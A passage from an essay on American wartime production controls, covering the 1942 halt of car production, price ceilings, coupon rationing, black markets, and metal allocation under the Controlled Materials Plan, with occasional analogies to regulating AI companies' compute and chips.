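Even after the August order, the government expected the industry to keep making cars. That autumn, officials set the passenger-car quota for January 1942 at about half the output of the previous January. After the attack on Pearl Harbor on 7 December, the OPM instead banned the sale of new cars from 2 January and announced that production would stop within weeks, according to the Evening Post's *Turning Over to War* (1942).

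More than 400 dealers met a committee of the House of Representatives and won one last delay. The government moved the end of production from 15 January to 2 February, according to Seton Hall University's *Government Bans U.S. Auto Production* (1942). Donald Nelson, the chairman of the new War Production Board, then issued the order, which covered cars and light trucks. Production ended eight weeks after Pearl Harbor, following negotiations over percentage cuts that had lasted most of 1941.

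Conversion to war work began just as quickly but took much longer to finish. In January and February the companies invited columnists to Detroit to watch them make up for lost time. By the end of March Ford's line for tank engines, at its Lincoln plant, was 90 per cent tooled, according to Reuther, citing Edsel Ford, the company's president. Some of that work may have begun before the halt. Binding every maker had taken less than two months, but getting the full benefit took more than a year and a half. National war production did not peak until late 1943, according to *Industrial Mobilization*, a chapter on the history of the American war effort, and even then output could have been higher.

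The makers also remained rivals after they had stopped selling cars. On 31 March 1942 Reuther and Charles Wilson, the president of General Motors, debated before the press whether the industry had converted as fast as possible, according to *Debate; Reuther Plan ‑ WPR and C.E. Wilson* (1942), a newspaper account. Reuther complained that three companies were building the same M4 tank with three different engines. Chrysler had joined several car engines together, General Motors was using a pair of diesels, and Ford had cut down an aircraft engine. Each design needed its own tools and repair parts, and Reuther wanted Ford's engine in all the tanks.

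Wilson answered that the country had to take every engine it could get and could choose the best one when it had enough. This was reasonable in the short run, since standardising would have left some factories idle while Ford expanded. That December an army general announced that all medium tanks would get one standard engine. He did not name it, but press reports pointed to Ford's, according to the union's own release, which presented the decision as a vindication of Reuther. The order to stop making cars had ended the companies' competition for customers, but getting them to share a design took a separate decision by the army, the only buyer.

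### Why no maker went first

The companies gave a technical explanation, maintaining in December 1940 that only 10 or 15 per cent of the industry's facilities could do defence work. By October 1941 Alex Taub, an engineer who had worked for the British, was telling a congressional committee that the makers freely admitted to 50 per cent, and that some areas might reach 70. The machines had not changed much in those ten months, but the industry had lost half its car quota and so had more reason to look for other uses for them.

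Some of the doubt was still justified. When Ford began making aircraft engines under licence in 1941, the first tests showed that car workers struggled with the finer tolerances. Clark also points out that any estimate of the percentage of machines that could be converted was meaningless until the army and navy said what they wanted, since almost every machine could have helped to make trucks but fewer could have helped to make machine guns. Technical difficulty explains why Detroit could not have produced Reuther's planes in six months, but not why the makers built more cars in 1941 than in 1940, since building fewer needed no new tools.

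Profit is a much better explanation. Defense Media Network's *Automobile Factories Switched to War Production as America Entered World War II* describes 1941 as a boom year in which executives were reluctant to convert more plants. Three large companies earned $430.6 million in the first nine months, more than in all of 1940. Wilson later said that General Motors had been doing its car business "with our left hand" that year, and a reporter remarked that it was a pretty good hand to keep in operation. The tax on extra profits weakened this motive but did not remove it, because a company still kept 38 cents of each additional dollar and held on to its dealers and its place in the market.

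It is harder to show how much the makers feared one another. EBSCO's *American automobile industry in the 1940s* says that executives worried about losing civilian customers if they converted factories while demand was high. The clearest evidence comes from the refrigerator industry. In July 1941 the navy's under secretary told the OPM that General Electric was willing to convert its refrigerator factories to defence work if the other manufacturers did the same. The War Department's under secretary suggested calling the industry together to reach a general agreement. The government had already arranged for companies to hold such meetings without risking antitrust prosecution. A week later General Electric was considering defence orders for its refrigerator plant, and Frigidaire, owned by General Motors, was already making machine guns.

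General Electric's offer suggests that the company objected less to the sacrifice than to making it alone. The April agreement on cars addressed the same concern by cutting every maker's production by a fifth, so that none lost ground to its competitors. This works only while equal cuts are acceptable, and Knudsen had already warned that the next round would have to be unequal. Companies rarely volunteer for the larger share of an unequal cut, but an official can impose it. When the government imposed quotas, the makers adapted quickly, and by November the three largest were ready to accept a year's production of 2 million cars.

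The companies' rivalry was strongest over Reuther's proposed pool. Clark thought they objected much more to the pool, and to sharing control with the union, than to converting machines. The pool would have required Chrysler to give Ford engineering secrets in peacetime. An AI company would have a similar objection to a pacing plan that required it to share its training methods with competitors, which is one reason to keep compute limits separate from joint research.

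Clark laid most of the blame on the country's mood. Americans wanted new cars, the armed forces had not ordered enough weapons to fill the factories, and Washington still hoped to produce both weapons and consumer goods. The OPM's minutes support part of this. Knudsen toured sixty plants in July 1941 and found little sense of urgency, particularly west of Minneapolis. But the government did not simply follow the public. On 9 July Roosevelt had asked for immediate action to convert a substantial part of the big factories still making consumer goods, and acknowledged that this would involve expense and some delay. Clark also quotes a report by John Tolan's House committee, which blamed manufacturers for their reluctance and the defence agencies for not requiring conversion.

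The order of events helps to separate these causes. The government halved car production in August 1941, while the country was at peace, profits were high and the makers were still competing. A deep cut therefore did not require a declaration of war, though a complete stop probably did. This is the more encouraging part of the story for AI, because it suggests that a government can restrict a profitable, competitive industry before a disaster forces it to act.

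Clark found the union as worried about the August order as the executives were. Union statisticians calculated that the 50 per cent cut would put between 100,000 and 150,000 car workers out of a job by January. Reuther's members had wanted to take on war work while still making cars.

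## Price ceilings and coupon rationing

In 1942, Americans had more money than there were goods to spend it on, partly because car production had stopped. War orders paid wages and profits, while factories that had made cars and refrigerators switched to weapons. *Fighting Inflation*, another chapter of the Bureau of the Budget's official history, puts the excess of consumer demand over supply that year at about $17 billion. Without controls, prices would have risen until enough people could no longer afford to buy. Instead, the government set legal maximum prices, called price ceilings, and rationed the scarcest goods by coupon.

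### Why a price ceiling needs rationing

Suppose a town receives 40 pounds of coffee a week whatever the price, and its people want to buy 100 − 10P pounds at a price of P dollars a pound. The market price is $6, because at that price people want 100 − 60 = 40 pounds, which is the whole supply. If the government sets a ceiling of $4, people want 100 − 40 = 60 pounds, 20 more than the town receives.

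The ceiling does not determine who goes without. The grocer may serve whoever comes first, or favour friends. Even if the coffee goes to the people who would pay the most for it, the next buyer would pay almost $6 for another pound, about $2 above the legal price. Buyer and grocer can share that $2 by breaking the law, so the gap measures the temptation to cheat. The temptation grows with incomes. If war wages raise demand to 140 − 10P, the market price rises to $10 and the gap to $6, with the same supply and ceiling.

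Queuing is legal but wasteful. People will keep joining the queue until the time they spend waiting is worth about $2 per pound of coffee, so the town loses time worth about as much as the $80 it saves.

Coupons can replace the queue. The government issues 40 coupons, each good for one pound, and forbids anyone to sell coffee without one. A family with a coupon no longer needs to rush to the shop or bribe the grocer. Someone without a coupon would still pay about $2 to get one, so officials have to guard against theft and forgery. They also have to issue the right number. If official error or forgery puts 50 coupons into circulation, ten holders will be unable to buy coffee.

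### From requests to a general ceiling

The government first relied on voluntary restraint to control prices, as it had with petrol. During 1941 the price administrator, Leon Henderson, urged businesses to hold their prices down but had no real penalty for those who refused. According to *Fighting Inflation*, this penalised the businessmen who foresaw the danger of inflation and wanted to prevent it. A firm that kept its prices low gave up income that a less scrupulous competitor kept, and an AI company that slowed down alone would be in the same position. Consumer prices rose 10 per cent between December 1940 and December 1941, and producer prices 17 per cent, according to economist Robert Higgs's *The Two-Price System* (FEE, 2009).

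Bernard Baruch, who had directed industrial mobilisation in the First World War, wanted a single ceiling over all prices, wages and rents. Officials preferred to cap commodities one at a time, which would let a price rise where the country needed more supply. The Emergency Price Control Act, which became law on 30 January 1942, took this selective approach. It left a large gap in the control of farm prices, because farm organisations had secured a rule that no ceiling on a farm product could fall below 110 per cent of "parity", the price that would give farmers the purchasing power they had from 1909 to 1914. If any of three past market prices was higher, the highest of them became the minimum for the ceiling.

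Prices kept climbing, and on 28 April 1942 the OPA issued the General Maximum Price Regulation. It barred sellers from charging more than their highest March 1942 price for almost everything consumers bought.

The regulation ran into trouble within weeks. The farm rule exempted eggs, poultry, milk, flour and lamb, and by September their prices had risen by an average of 3.5 per cent a month since May. Rising farm prices then cut into shops' margins. One retailer restocking canned asparagus would have had to pay $2 a case wholesale and could legally charge only $1.75. In May and June, with record crops in the fields, packers and distributors threatened to stop work unless they got higher prices, and the OPA raised some ceilings to bring in the harvest.

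The agency was also too new to administer such a broad order. Hundreds of firms claiming hardship overwhelmed the Washington office, many district offices had opened in name only, and the agency's lawyers wrote rules that the public found hard to understand. Shoppers could hardly check a ceiling that depended on what each seller had charged in March. For many goods, the OPA later replaced these ceilings with fixed prices in dollars and cents.

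In September Roosevelt told Congress that he would act alone if it did not close the farm gap by 1 October. Congress passed the Stabilization Act on 2 October. The law let the OPA cap farm prices at parity, or at their highest level between January and mid-September 1942 if that was higher, and it directed the president to stabilise wages as well.

### Holding the line

Consumer prices still rose by about 7 per cent in the year to May 1943. OPA economists had been adjusting individual prices to cure shortages, and each adjustment brought complaints of unfairness. On 8 April 1943 Roosevelt issued what he called a "hold-the-line order", which froze most prices and allowed general wage rises only to correct substandard living conditions. He said the way to hold the line was "to stop trying to find justifications" for exceptions. The economic historian Hugh Rockoff opens *World War II*, a chapter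 of his history of American price controls, with those words.

The government also paid subsidies so that processors could pay farmers more without raising prices for shoppers. The Office of Price Administration's *The Essential Role of Subsidies in the Stabilization Program* (1944) reported no significant change in the cost-of-living index since April 1943. The agency had an interest in reporting stable prices, but a separate body, the Bureau of Labor Statistics, compiled the index. The Bureau's consumer price index moved as follows.

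| Period | State of the controls | Rise in consumer prices | Approximate yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1940 to December 1941 | Mostly requests | 10% | 10% |
| May 1942 to May 1943 | General ceiling with gaps | 7% | 7% |
| May 1943 to June 1946 | Hold-the-line order | 7% | 2% |
| June 1946 to March 1947 | Lapse, partial revival, decontrol | 17% | 23% |

In July 1946, just after the OPA's powers had lapsed, the index rose by nearly 6 per cent in a single month.

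The line on prices held for three years, though less firmly than the index shows. The index only partly reflects black-market payments and declines in quality at the same price. Some of its jump in 1946 therefore came from increases that had already happened. In an article on price controls for Econlib, an online economics library, Rockoff argues that when governments create too much money, controls only replace steady inflation with slow inflation followed by fast inflation.

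Taxes could have removed more of the pressure. In fiscal year 1943 the United States expected to cover about 26 per cent of its war spending by taxation, compared with 53 per cent in Britain and 55 per cent in Canada. In terms of the coffee example, Washington fixed the price while continuing to give the townspeople money to spend, which made the temptation to cheat larger than it needed to be.

### Certificates, stamps and points

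The OPA distributed goods on the principles of equity, which meant the same amount for everyone, and essentiality, which meant more for those whose work mattered most to the war, according to *The Veterans Gas Ration*, a case study by the political scientist William Riker (1952). Tyres followed the second principle. From January 1942 dealers could sell them only to customers with purchase certificates, which local boards issued only to applicants they found eligible. Rubber boots likewise went only to workers who needed them in essential industries such as mining.

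Sugar followed the first principle. In May 1942 it became the first food to be rationed nationally. According to the Oregon Secretary of State's *Rationing*, families queued at local schools, where teachers and volunteers took sworn statements of how much sugar they already had at home. Each family then received books holding a year's coupons. Each coupon bought a fixed weight, five pounds in one period, and everyone was entitled to the same amount.

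Sugar could be rationed by fixed weight because one bag is much like another, but this would not have worked for tinned food or meat. A family might want beans one week and corn the next, and a coupon for each kind of tin would have left some people with coupons they could not use. The OPA therefore introduced points, giving each person 48 blue points a month for tinned, dried, frozen and bottled food, and 64 red points for meat, fish and dairy products. Each of these foods had a price in points as well as in money, and shoppers had to pay both.

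If a tin of beans required 14 points and a tin of corn 8, one person's 48 blue points for the month would buy three tins of beans with 6 points left over, or six tins of corn. When beans ran short, the OPA could raise their point value to move shoppers towards corn without letting richer families outbid poorer ones. Babies received as many points as adults, so a family of four had 192 blue and 256 red points a month.

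The stamps expired at the end of each rationing period, which stopped people from saving them for one large purchase. At first grocers could not give change in points, so the standard advice was to use high-value stamps first. In 1944, one-point tokens made it possible to give change. Americans handed over about three billion stamps a month. Grocers passed the stamps to wholesalers, who passed them to manufacturers, who had to account for them to the government.

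### Petrol coupons and the rubber shortage

Petrol rationing began in 17 eastern states on 15 May 1942, limiting drivers to three gallons a week unless they had an X card, which allowed unlimited petrol for essential use. Two hundred members of Congress applied for X cards and got them, and newspapers across the country ridiculed them for it.

Petrol was plentiful in the rest of the country, but Americans were short of tyres. Unrestricted driving would have worn out tyres that nobody could replace, and the war factories needed workers who relied on cars. In Michigan, 635,000 of 850,000 war workers had to get to work by car, according to American Heritage. The Petroleum Industry War Council, an industry body, warned that the 29.6 million roadworthy cars of 1942 would fall to one million by the end of 1944. Its forecast was an alarming guess, but it was right that the number would fall.

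Roosevelt was reluctant to ration petrol in states that had plenty of it, particularly before the congressional elections that November. He asked Baruch to chair a committee on rubber, which recommended nationwide petrol rationing in September. The system started on 1 December with a speed limit of 35 miles an hour. William Jeffers, who ran the rubber programme, said the purpose of rationing was to keep cars on the road.

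Each motorist had a book of coupons and a lettered windscreen sticker that let everyone see how much the local board had granted.

| Ration | Who received it | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| A | Every car owner | At first four gallons a week, enough for about 60 miles |
| B | People who needed a car to get to work, and some others | According to need, up to a limit |
| C | Doctors, some war workers and others whose driving was essential to the war or public health | According to need, with no upper limit |
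| T | Lorry drivers | A separate allowance |

The average car covered 9,663 miles in 1941 and 6,366 in 1943, a fall of about a third. There were also 3.7 million fewer cars on the road, so total driving fell by a larger share than driving per car. Civilian petrol consumption fell from 18 billion gallons in 1941 to 14.4 billion in 1942, and by another fifth in 1943. Some of the saving came from the speed limit, tyre rationing and petrol shortages in the East. Even so, the cut went far beyond anything Ickes's appeals had achieved in 1941, despite prosperity and people's love of driving.

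Petrol itself later became scarce almost everywhere. *Gasoline Rationing in the United States, I* (Maxwell and Balcom, 1946) describes how the shortage spread from the East Coast to the Midwest and the Gulf, then to the mountain and Pacific states. In March 1944 the Office of Price Administration cut the basic ration to two gallons a week nationwide.

The programme's worst mistake was a ban on all pleasure driving in the East, which the OPA imposed on 7 January 1943 whatever coupons a motorist held. Inspectors questioned people on their way to concerts and ball games, who risked losing their rations. Owners could make one trip to close up a summer house, but they had to drive straight back. Chester Bowles, then head of rationing in Connecticut and later of the whole OPA, called the ban a fiasco and thought it impossible to enforce. The agency dropped it in September. Station attendants could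 enforce rationing by counting coupons, but inspectors enforcing the ban had to guess why people were driving. Regulators would face a similar difficulty if they allowed AI companies to use compute for some kinds of research but not others.

### Neighbours on the ration board

Within weeks of Pearl Harbor, the OPA and the state governors set up a network of 8,000 local boards, which at first rationed only tyres. The boards' volunteers later decided who needed more than the basic petrol ration, and about half of all car owners obtained a B or C sticker for a larger one. It was hard to exaggerate the distance to work to a volunteer who lived in the next street. In Dunkirk, New York, a woman wrote to her board asking it not to give her husband a B sticker, because he wanted it "to go out with other women." Living so close to applicants also made it easy for volunteers to do them favours.

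Washington tried to limit the boards' discretion with detailed rules. A Gasoline Eligibility Committee set the main classes and added about 25 special cases, such as travel for medical care. It denied C rations to city lawyers but allowed them to country lawyers. Each board also had a fixed quota of "hardship" gasoline for needs the rules had not foreseen. The quota mattered because, as Riker explains, coupons would have lost their value if officials had granted exceptions too freely, just as they would if officials printed 50 coupons for 40 pounds of coffee.

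Riker's case shows how fairness could weaken the rules. In the spring of 1945, returning soldiers began asking for petrol, and board members hated to refuse them. Many boards used their hardship quotas to give them what was in effect a veterans' ration, which brought bad publicity to nearby boards that could not do the same. James Hyne, a lawyer in the gasoline branch, asked why veterans should not then get extra meat points too. He wanted any reward to be in money, so that it would not use up war materials. His superiors expected to have to give way soon.

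Most of the special cases could be justified by need, but one was for a man whose friend in Congress supported the OPA. Riker considers this exceptional. The pressure came mainly from the boards, and very little of it came from the veterans.

### Black markets and hidden price rises

Thieves targeted petrol coupons because they were small and worth money. In the first 18 months of rationing, robbers took coupons for 300 million gallons, about six days' civilian supply, from OPA boards in 650 raids. Some offices held far more coupons than they needed, and investigators found one with enough to last 137 years of war. Forgers turned from banknotes to coupons. Members of Detroit's Purple Gang arrived in Boston with 26,000 fake A coupons sewn into their overcoats.

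The criminals sold coupons mainly to filling stations, for 8 to 15 cents each. Dealers sold petrol to favoured customers without asking for coupons, then gave the wholesaler illegal ones to cover the difference. Other dealers ignored the rules. In 1943 Mike Miller, a writer for Collier's magazine, drove from the Mexican border to the Canadian one on petrol bought without proper coupons, much of it at the regular price. Automobile and American Life's *Gasoline Rationing and the Black Market During WWII* (2015) also reports that truckers passed on coupons they had not used.

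In March 1944 the OPA said that the black market was draining 2.5 million gallons of petrol a day and that half of all coupons in some communities were counterfeit, according to the Northern Advocate's *Petrol Blackmarket Greatest Racket Yet* (1944). The 2.5 million gallons were about 5 per cent of the daily civilian supply. A contemporary estimate of $1 billion a month for the illegal coupon trade cannot be right, because it would imply more than $13 for each of those gallons.

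Meat was harder to police than petrol. One gallon of petrol is much like another, but a butcher could sell a poor cut as a good one or leave extra fat and bone on it. This illegal trade was called the "red market", according to the Oregon Secretary of State. Rockoff has warned that illegal trade leaves poor statistics, so any estimate of its size has a wide margin of error.

Ordinary businesses and landlords, rather than criminals, carried out many of the evasions. Makers added fat to hamburger and used worse ingredients in sweets, and landlords put off repairs. If a chocolate bar shrinks from two ounces to one and a half and still costs five cents, its price per ounce has risen by a third. Clothing manufacturers dropped their cheap lines, forcing customers to buy more expensive ones, and the government repeatedly failed to stop them. Officials could specify how much lean meat a hamburger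 must contain, but someone then had to check that sellers complied.

### Penalties and compliance

Anyone convicted of breaking an OPA price or rent order risked a year in prison and a $5,000 fine. A court could suspend a seller's licence to deal in the controlled goods for up to a year. An overcharged customer could sue for three times the overcharge or $50, whichever was more, which gave shoppers a reason to check prices. Under petrol rationing, more than 4,000 stations lost their licences and 32,500 drivers lost their coupons.

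These numbers are small compared with the number of offences. There were about 225,000 filling stations, and the sociologist Marshall Clinard concluded in *The Black Market* (1952), a study of the black market as white-collar crime, that between 20 and 50 per cent of their operators broke the rules at some point. If so, between 4 and 9 per cent of the offenders lost their licences. Higgs reports in an article for the Independent Institute that the OPA warned one business in five across the whole economy and charged one in fifteen. Few of them went to court, and the fines were usually small. The agency had between 2,000 and 5,000 investigators at different times, and more than 600,000 retail shops were under price control, according to a count Kugel cites in an article for the Warfare History Network.

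Tracing coupons worked better than pursuing motorists. *Gasoline Rationing in the United States, II* (Maxwell and Balcom, 1946) describes a "flowback" system, in which coupons passed back up the supply chain from the filling station. The OPA periodically cancelled old series of coupons, required drivers to endorse each coupon, and from March 1944 put serial numbers on B and C coupons. By the winter of 1944 its monitoring centres could trace forgeries to the dealer who had accepted them and deduct the gallons from his next deliveries, which gave dealers a reason to check coupons closely.

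Britain had less evasion than the United States. *Compliance with Price Controls in the United States and the United Kingdom* (Mills and Rockoff, 1987) considers several explanations and attributes the difference to tighter British control of production. The British controlled every stage, limited the range of products at each one, and spent relatively more on management and enforcement. This explanation fits the American evidence. A manufacturer limited to a few specified products has less room to lower their quality, and shops cannot illegally sell goods that suppliers are unable to produce. Americans would have found this degree of control hard to accept.

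Large American companies also complied fairly well. John Kenneth Galbraith, a senior OPA official during the war, thought big firms were easy to control because they had many administrators who could apply the rules. In *The Response of the Giant Corporations to Wage and Price Controls*, Rockoff tested this against a sample of court cases and the recollections of former officials. He judged their compliance good but found that it depended on limits on materials and on wage bargaining. A company that could not obtain more steel or bid for more workers had less to gain by breaking a ceiling. Frontier AI companies are also few and large, so they too would be easier to watch than filling stations. But Rockoff's finding suggests that they would comply best with a rule on their conduct if the government also controlled the supply of chips.

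### The economists' objection and the case for fair shares

Most economists oppose price controls. In a survey published in 1992, 74 per cent disagreed that wage and price controls are a useful way to control inflation. Their basic objection is that a low price discourages production as well as encouraging demand, so the shortage is usually worse than it would be if supply were fixed. Controls also tend to spread. In December 1941, when buyers rushed to buy imported Pacific oils, the OPA had to cap the prices of cottonseed oil and lard as well, because manufacturers could use one in place of another. Rockoff says the whole American programme grew in this way.

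Higgs goes further in the Independent Institute's *A Bogus Example of Controlling Inflation with Price Controls*, arguing that the controls failed to stop the inflation that wartime money creation had set off. This is persuasive for the war and its aftermath as a whole, but less so for the three years when the controls held prices down. The dispute revived in 2022, when the historian Meg Jacobs and the economist Isabella Weber proposed selective price caps on the wartime model. The Cato Institute's *Let's Not Romanticize World War II Price Controls* replied that the selective caps of 1941 had failed and that a general ceiling had to replace them. Both claims are true, although the early caps also had weak legal backing and left out wages and much of the food supply.

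Defenders of the controls can argue that delaying price rises was useful. A price rise in 1943 would have set off wage claims and strikes while the country needed weapons, whereas the rise in 1946 came when factories could return to making consumer goods. In April 1946 more than 50 economists, including the free-market thinkers Frank Knight and Henry Simons, asked Congress to keep the controls for another year because they feared that ending them suddenly would cause an inflationary spiral. In *Drastic Measures*, Rockoff (1984) concludes from the whole of American history that controls can sometimes do more good than harm, especially if they are temporary, though he thinks such cases are rare.

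The other defence of rationing is fairness. E. W. Eggen, an OPA official in Oregon, said on the radio in 1943 that without rationing the woman who reached the grocer first would get the coffee, while a woman working in a defence plant or a mother who could not leave her children to stand in line would get none. High prices would have ended the queues but excluded the poor. An equal ration serves people better than a market when they differ much more in income than in need, as they did with sugar. It serves them worse when needs vary widely, so the OPA could not give every motorist the same amount of petrol.

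Economists suggest letting people sell their coupons as a compromise. In the coffee town, a poor family could sell a coupon for $2 to a neighbour who wanted the coffee more, and both would gain. The OPA refused to allow this. It forbade people even to lend a ration book to a friend and told them to destroy stamps they did not need, on the grounds that anyone who used another person's stamps would get more than a fair share. These rules wasted some of the benefit of rationing, and many people ignored them.

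Fair shares nevertheless made the system tolerable. In August 1942, 71 per cent of Gallup respondents approved of freezing wages, salaries and food costs, with almost no difference between farmers and city dwellers. Bowles later estimated that 2 to 5 per cent of the population was dishonest by nature and that 20 per cent would obey any rule. He thought the remaining 75 per cent wanted to be honest but did not want to be taken for fools. These were an administrator's impressions, but they match the history of petrol rationing. Motorists put up with large cuts that they thought everyone shared, but resented the pleasure-driving ban.

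If Bowles was right, most people's restraint depended on what they believed others were doing, and enforcement mattered partly because it reassured honest people. Competing AI companies would need more reassurance than motorists did, because each company has more to lose when others cheat.

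## Allocating steel, copper and aluminium among war producers

While coupons limited what households could buy, the War Production Board (WPB) separately controlled how much metal factories could buy. These controls are a closer parallel for AI because factories bought metal to build things, as AI companies buy chips, and each had good reason to ask for more than its share. The government first ranked the factories' orders. When that failed, it tried to set each factory's purchases from Washington. In 1943 it settled on rationing steel, copper and aluminium and leaving most of the detail to the buyers.

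### Priority ratings

Officials attached priority ratings to war contracts, and a manufacturer had to fill higher-rated orders before lower-rated ones. Landon-Lane and Rockoff (1996), in *The Paradox of Planning*, sum up the rule as "tanks before toasters". The scale originally had three letters, A, B and C, with ten grades under each, and A-1 was the highest.

Priority ratings set the order in which mills filled orders, but not how much metal each buyer could have. Suppose a mill can roll 100 tons of steel a month and holds orders for 40 tons with the top rating, A-1. The A-1 buyers get everything they need, and the rest share 60 tons. If officials grant more A-1 ratings and those orders reach 150 tons, the mill cannot deliver a third of that steel on time and has none left for anyone else. The rule for orders with equal ratings was to fill the earlier one first, so the navy could receive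 electrical equipment for ships a year from launching while the army waited on an urgent order.

Officials had an incentive to rate projects too highly, because they could not be blamed for a delay if they had given the project the highest rating, A-1. Prime contractors, the firms that sold directly to the government, could rate their own orders to subcontractors, and they also tended to choose A-1. The rating became merely a "hunting license" for materials, according to Landon-Lane and Rockoff. In November 1941 the government split A-1 into ten grades, from A-1-a to A-1-j, and later added higher ratings, but the same incentives applied to each new grade.

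The armed forces wanted more than the country could make, so better conduct by officials would not have solved the problem. In January 1942 the WPB totalled the forces' still incomplete programmes for the year at about $60 billion, against an estimated capacity of $40 billion. That spring its chairman, Donald Nelson, let the army and navy place contracts without the board's prior approval. By the summer, material shortages were briefly stopping scores of production lines, and perhaps hundreds, according to *Full Tide of War*, part of the Bureau of the Budget's official history. Some shipyards held steel that they could not use for 18 months, while the navy urgently needed escort vessels to fight submarines.

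Ratings were still useful when one factory had two urgent orders. A valve maker might have orders for both destroyer escorts and synthetic rubber plants, and somebody had to decide which came first. An article in the journal of the U.S. Naval Institute (1943) argued that nothing could replace priorities for this purpose, but warned that a flood of requests for special ratings usually pointed to a more basic problem.

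### The Production Requirements Plan

Under the Production Requirements Plan, each manufacturer reported its war contracts, their ratings and its stocks of materials to the WPB. The board then decided how much the plant could buy and which ratings it could put on the purchases. Contractors no longer rated raw materials themselves, and officials could use the reports to calculate total demand. After a trial that began in late 1941, the board made the plan compulsory for about 10,000 of the larger war contractors in October 1942.

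A month later the board announced a replacement for the plan. The old plan had covered a long list of materials, including many chemicals, and the board had neither the staff nor the time to organise the work. Some large industrialists and the army's supply chiefs called it unworkable, though the army wanted to distribute the metal itself and so was not a neutral critic. Time wrote that the plan had strangled in its own red tape. The plan's reports were useful in exposing large surplus stocks, but officials in Washington had to judge the needs of thousands of individual factories. A regulator would face roughly the same task if it had to approve every AI company's research projects one by one.

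### How the Controlled Materials Plan worked

Ferdinand Eberstadt, an investment banker who had worked on munitions for the army and navy, joined the War Production Board (WPB) in September 1942. A WPB committee had just returned from England recommending the British system of steel allocation. A group of car engineers wanted to give each prime contractor warrants for the metal its contracts required, and the armed services wanted fixed percentages to distribute as they pleased. Eberstadt met with the groups and British advisers behind locked doors, and they agreed on a compromise called the Controlled Materials Plan. The board announced it on 2 November 1942, put it partly into effect on 1 April 1943 and made it fully binding on 1 July.

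The plan rationed steel, copper and aluminium. The War Production Board's *General Instructions on Bills of Materials* (1942) defined these metals as "controlled materials" only in listed forms and shapes. In a hypothetical example, the army wants 2,000 tanks in the coming quarter, each containing 30 tons of steel. The tank builder and its suppliers draw up bills of materials, which list the metal in one unit of a product. These show that the builder buys 18 of the 30 tons and the suppliers buy the other 12. The army multiplies the 30 tons by 2,000 and includes 60,000 tons in its request to the Board.

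The army was a "claimant agency", a government body that requested metal for a group of users. There were seven at first and 13 by 1944, among them the navy, the Maritime Commission, which built merchant ships, and offices for exports, farming, housing and civilian goods. A WPB committee compared their requests with the expected supply and divided the metal among them. The actual figures for the last quarter of 1943, which Landon-Lane and Rockoff take from the board's reports, were as follows.

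| Material | Agencies asked for | Estimated supply | WPB allotted to agencies | Agencies passed to contractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon steel (million short tons) | 19.6 | 15.4 | 16.7 | 15.9 |
| Alloy steel (million short tons) | 2.94 | 2.41 | 2.61 | 2.42 |
| Copper (million pounds) | 450 | 345 | 364 | 331 |
| Copper alloys (million pounds) | 2,175 | 1,819 | 1,896 | 1,823 |
| Aluminium (million pounds) | 803 | 782 | 728 | 686 |

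The agencies received about 85 per cent of the carbon steel they had asked for. If the army cut its tank programme in the same proportion, it would have 51,000 tons for tanks, enough to build 1,700 of the 2,000 it had planned. The board left the army free to build all 2,000 instead and take the missing 9,000 tons from its trucks.

The army would then give the tank builder an allotment of 51,000 tons, with a number that identified the programme and the period. The builder would keep 30,600 tons for its own orders and pass on 20,400 to the makers of engines, tracks and other parts, who would divide their shares among their own suppliers. Each firm put the number on its order to the steel mill. The mill honoured orders that carried an allotment and reported its shipments to the WPB. Cheating was a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both.

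This chain would have been too long for bolts or electric motors, whose makers sold to many customers. The board classed such goods as "B" products and gave metal directly to their makers. Each maker had to file a separate application for every class of goods marked in the War Production Board's *Official CMP Class B Product List* (1942).

### Why three metals were enough

The War Production Board's *War Production in 1944* (1945) calls steel, copper and aluminium the "common denominators" of an economy too complex to control product by product. Almost every weapon and most durable civilian goods contained at least one of these metals, so planners could add up the needs of tanks, ships and radios in tons of metal. The United States had 184,000 manufacturing firms at the start of the war, but they drew these metals from a much smaller number of mills. An official could check a mill's orders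 against the allotments without understanding tanks or refrigerators.

Limiting the supply of metal also limited demand for other resources. An army with enough steel for 1,700 tanks did not need engines, glass and labour for 2,000. Advanced chips could play a similar role in AI, since every large model needs them and few companies make them.

The plan also removed the reward for seeking a higher rating, because every programme the board approved had an equal claim on the mills. Officials could always add a new top rating, but an allotment was a claim to a quantity of metal, like the coffee coupons in the earlier example. Allotments kept their value only if the board did not issue many more than the mills could honour.

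Landon-Lane and Rockoff therefore see the plan as a retreat from central planning. It covered fewer materials than the Production Requirements Plan and let the agencies divide metal among their contractors, who then divided it among their subcontractors.

Control of the metals was much less effective when the shortage was of components. There might be enough steel for all the ships due in a quarter but too few valves or motors to finish them. The metal's shape mattered as well as its weight. Charles E. Wilson, the president of General Electric (not the Charles Wilson of General Motors), supervised production schedules at the WPB. He reportedly complained that Eberstadt's division supplied aluminium in sizes and shapes that could not be made into the parts aircraft needed. Nelson took Wilson's side and dismissed Eberstadt in February 1943, before the plan had taken effect.

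That month the board also took control of scarce components. Makers of the listed items could deliver only on schedules it had approved, and for the scarcest items a buyer needed its permission even to place an order. It moved orders from overloaded factories to competitors with spare capacity. It also tried to trace each component to the weapon that would use it, first through a voluntary scheme and then, from September 1943, a compulsory one. This took so much paperwork that the board simplified the scheme the following February.

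### Limitation orders

Well before the new plan took effect, the government was limiting civilian production. A limitation order, or L order, stopped production of a good or capped it, sometimes at a percentage of firms' output in an earlier period. The first L order restricted car production, which was halted completely in February 1942. A materials order, or M order, governed a material and could ban its delivery for listed uses. On 23 February and 5 May 1942, Nelson issued orders that ended production of more than 400 civilian goods containing iron or steel, according to Gropman's *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II* (1996).

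The orders saved metal and freed factories for war work. Because each order covered a whole industry, a firm that stopped making refrigerators knew its rivals had to stop too.

The orders were hardest on small firms that could make nothing the forces wanted. The WPB let firms appeal, and in 1944 its industry divisions received 142,068 appeals, though almost half concerned a single order on telephones for consumers. The divisions granted or recommended relief in 69,239 cases and refused it in 60,621. The board said it could be more generous for most of that year because conditions had changed, so these figures probably understate how strict the orders were in 1942.

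The office that claimed metal for civilian goods got less than 1.5 per cent of the carbon steel the board allotted in 1944, while the military agencies got about 55 per cent. Civilians benefited from more than that 1.5 per cent, because farming, housing, railways and industrial repairs drew on other allotments.

### Padding, hoarding and paperwork

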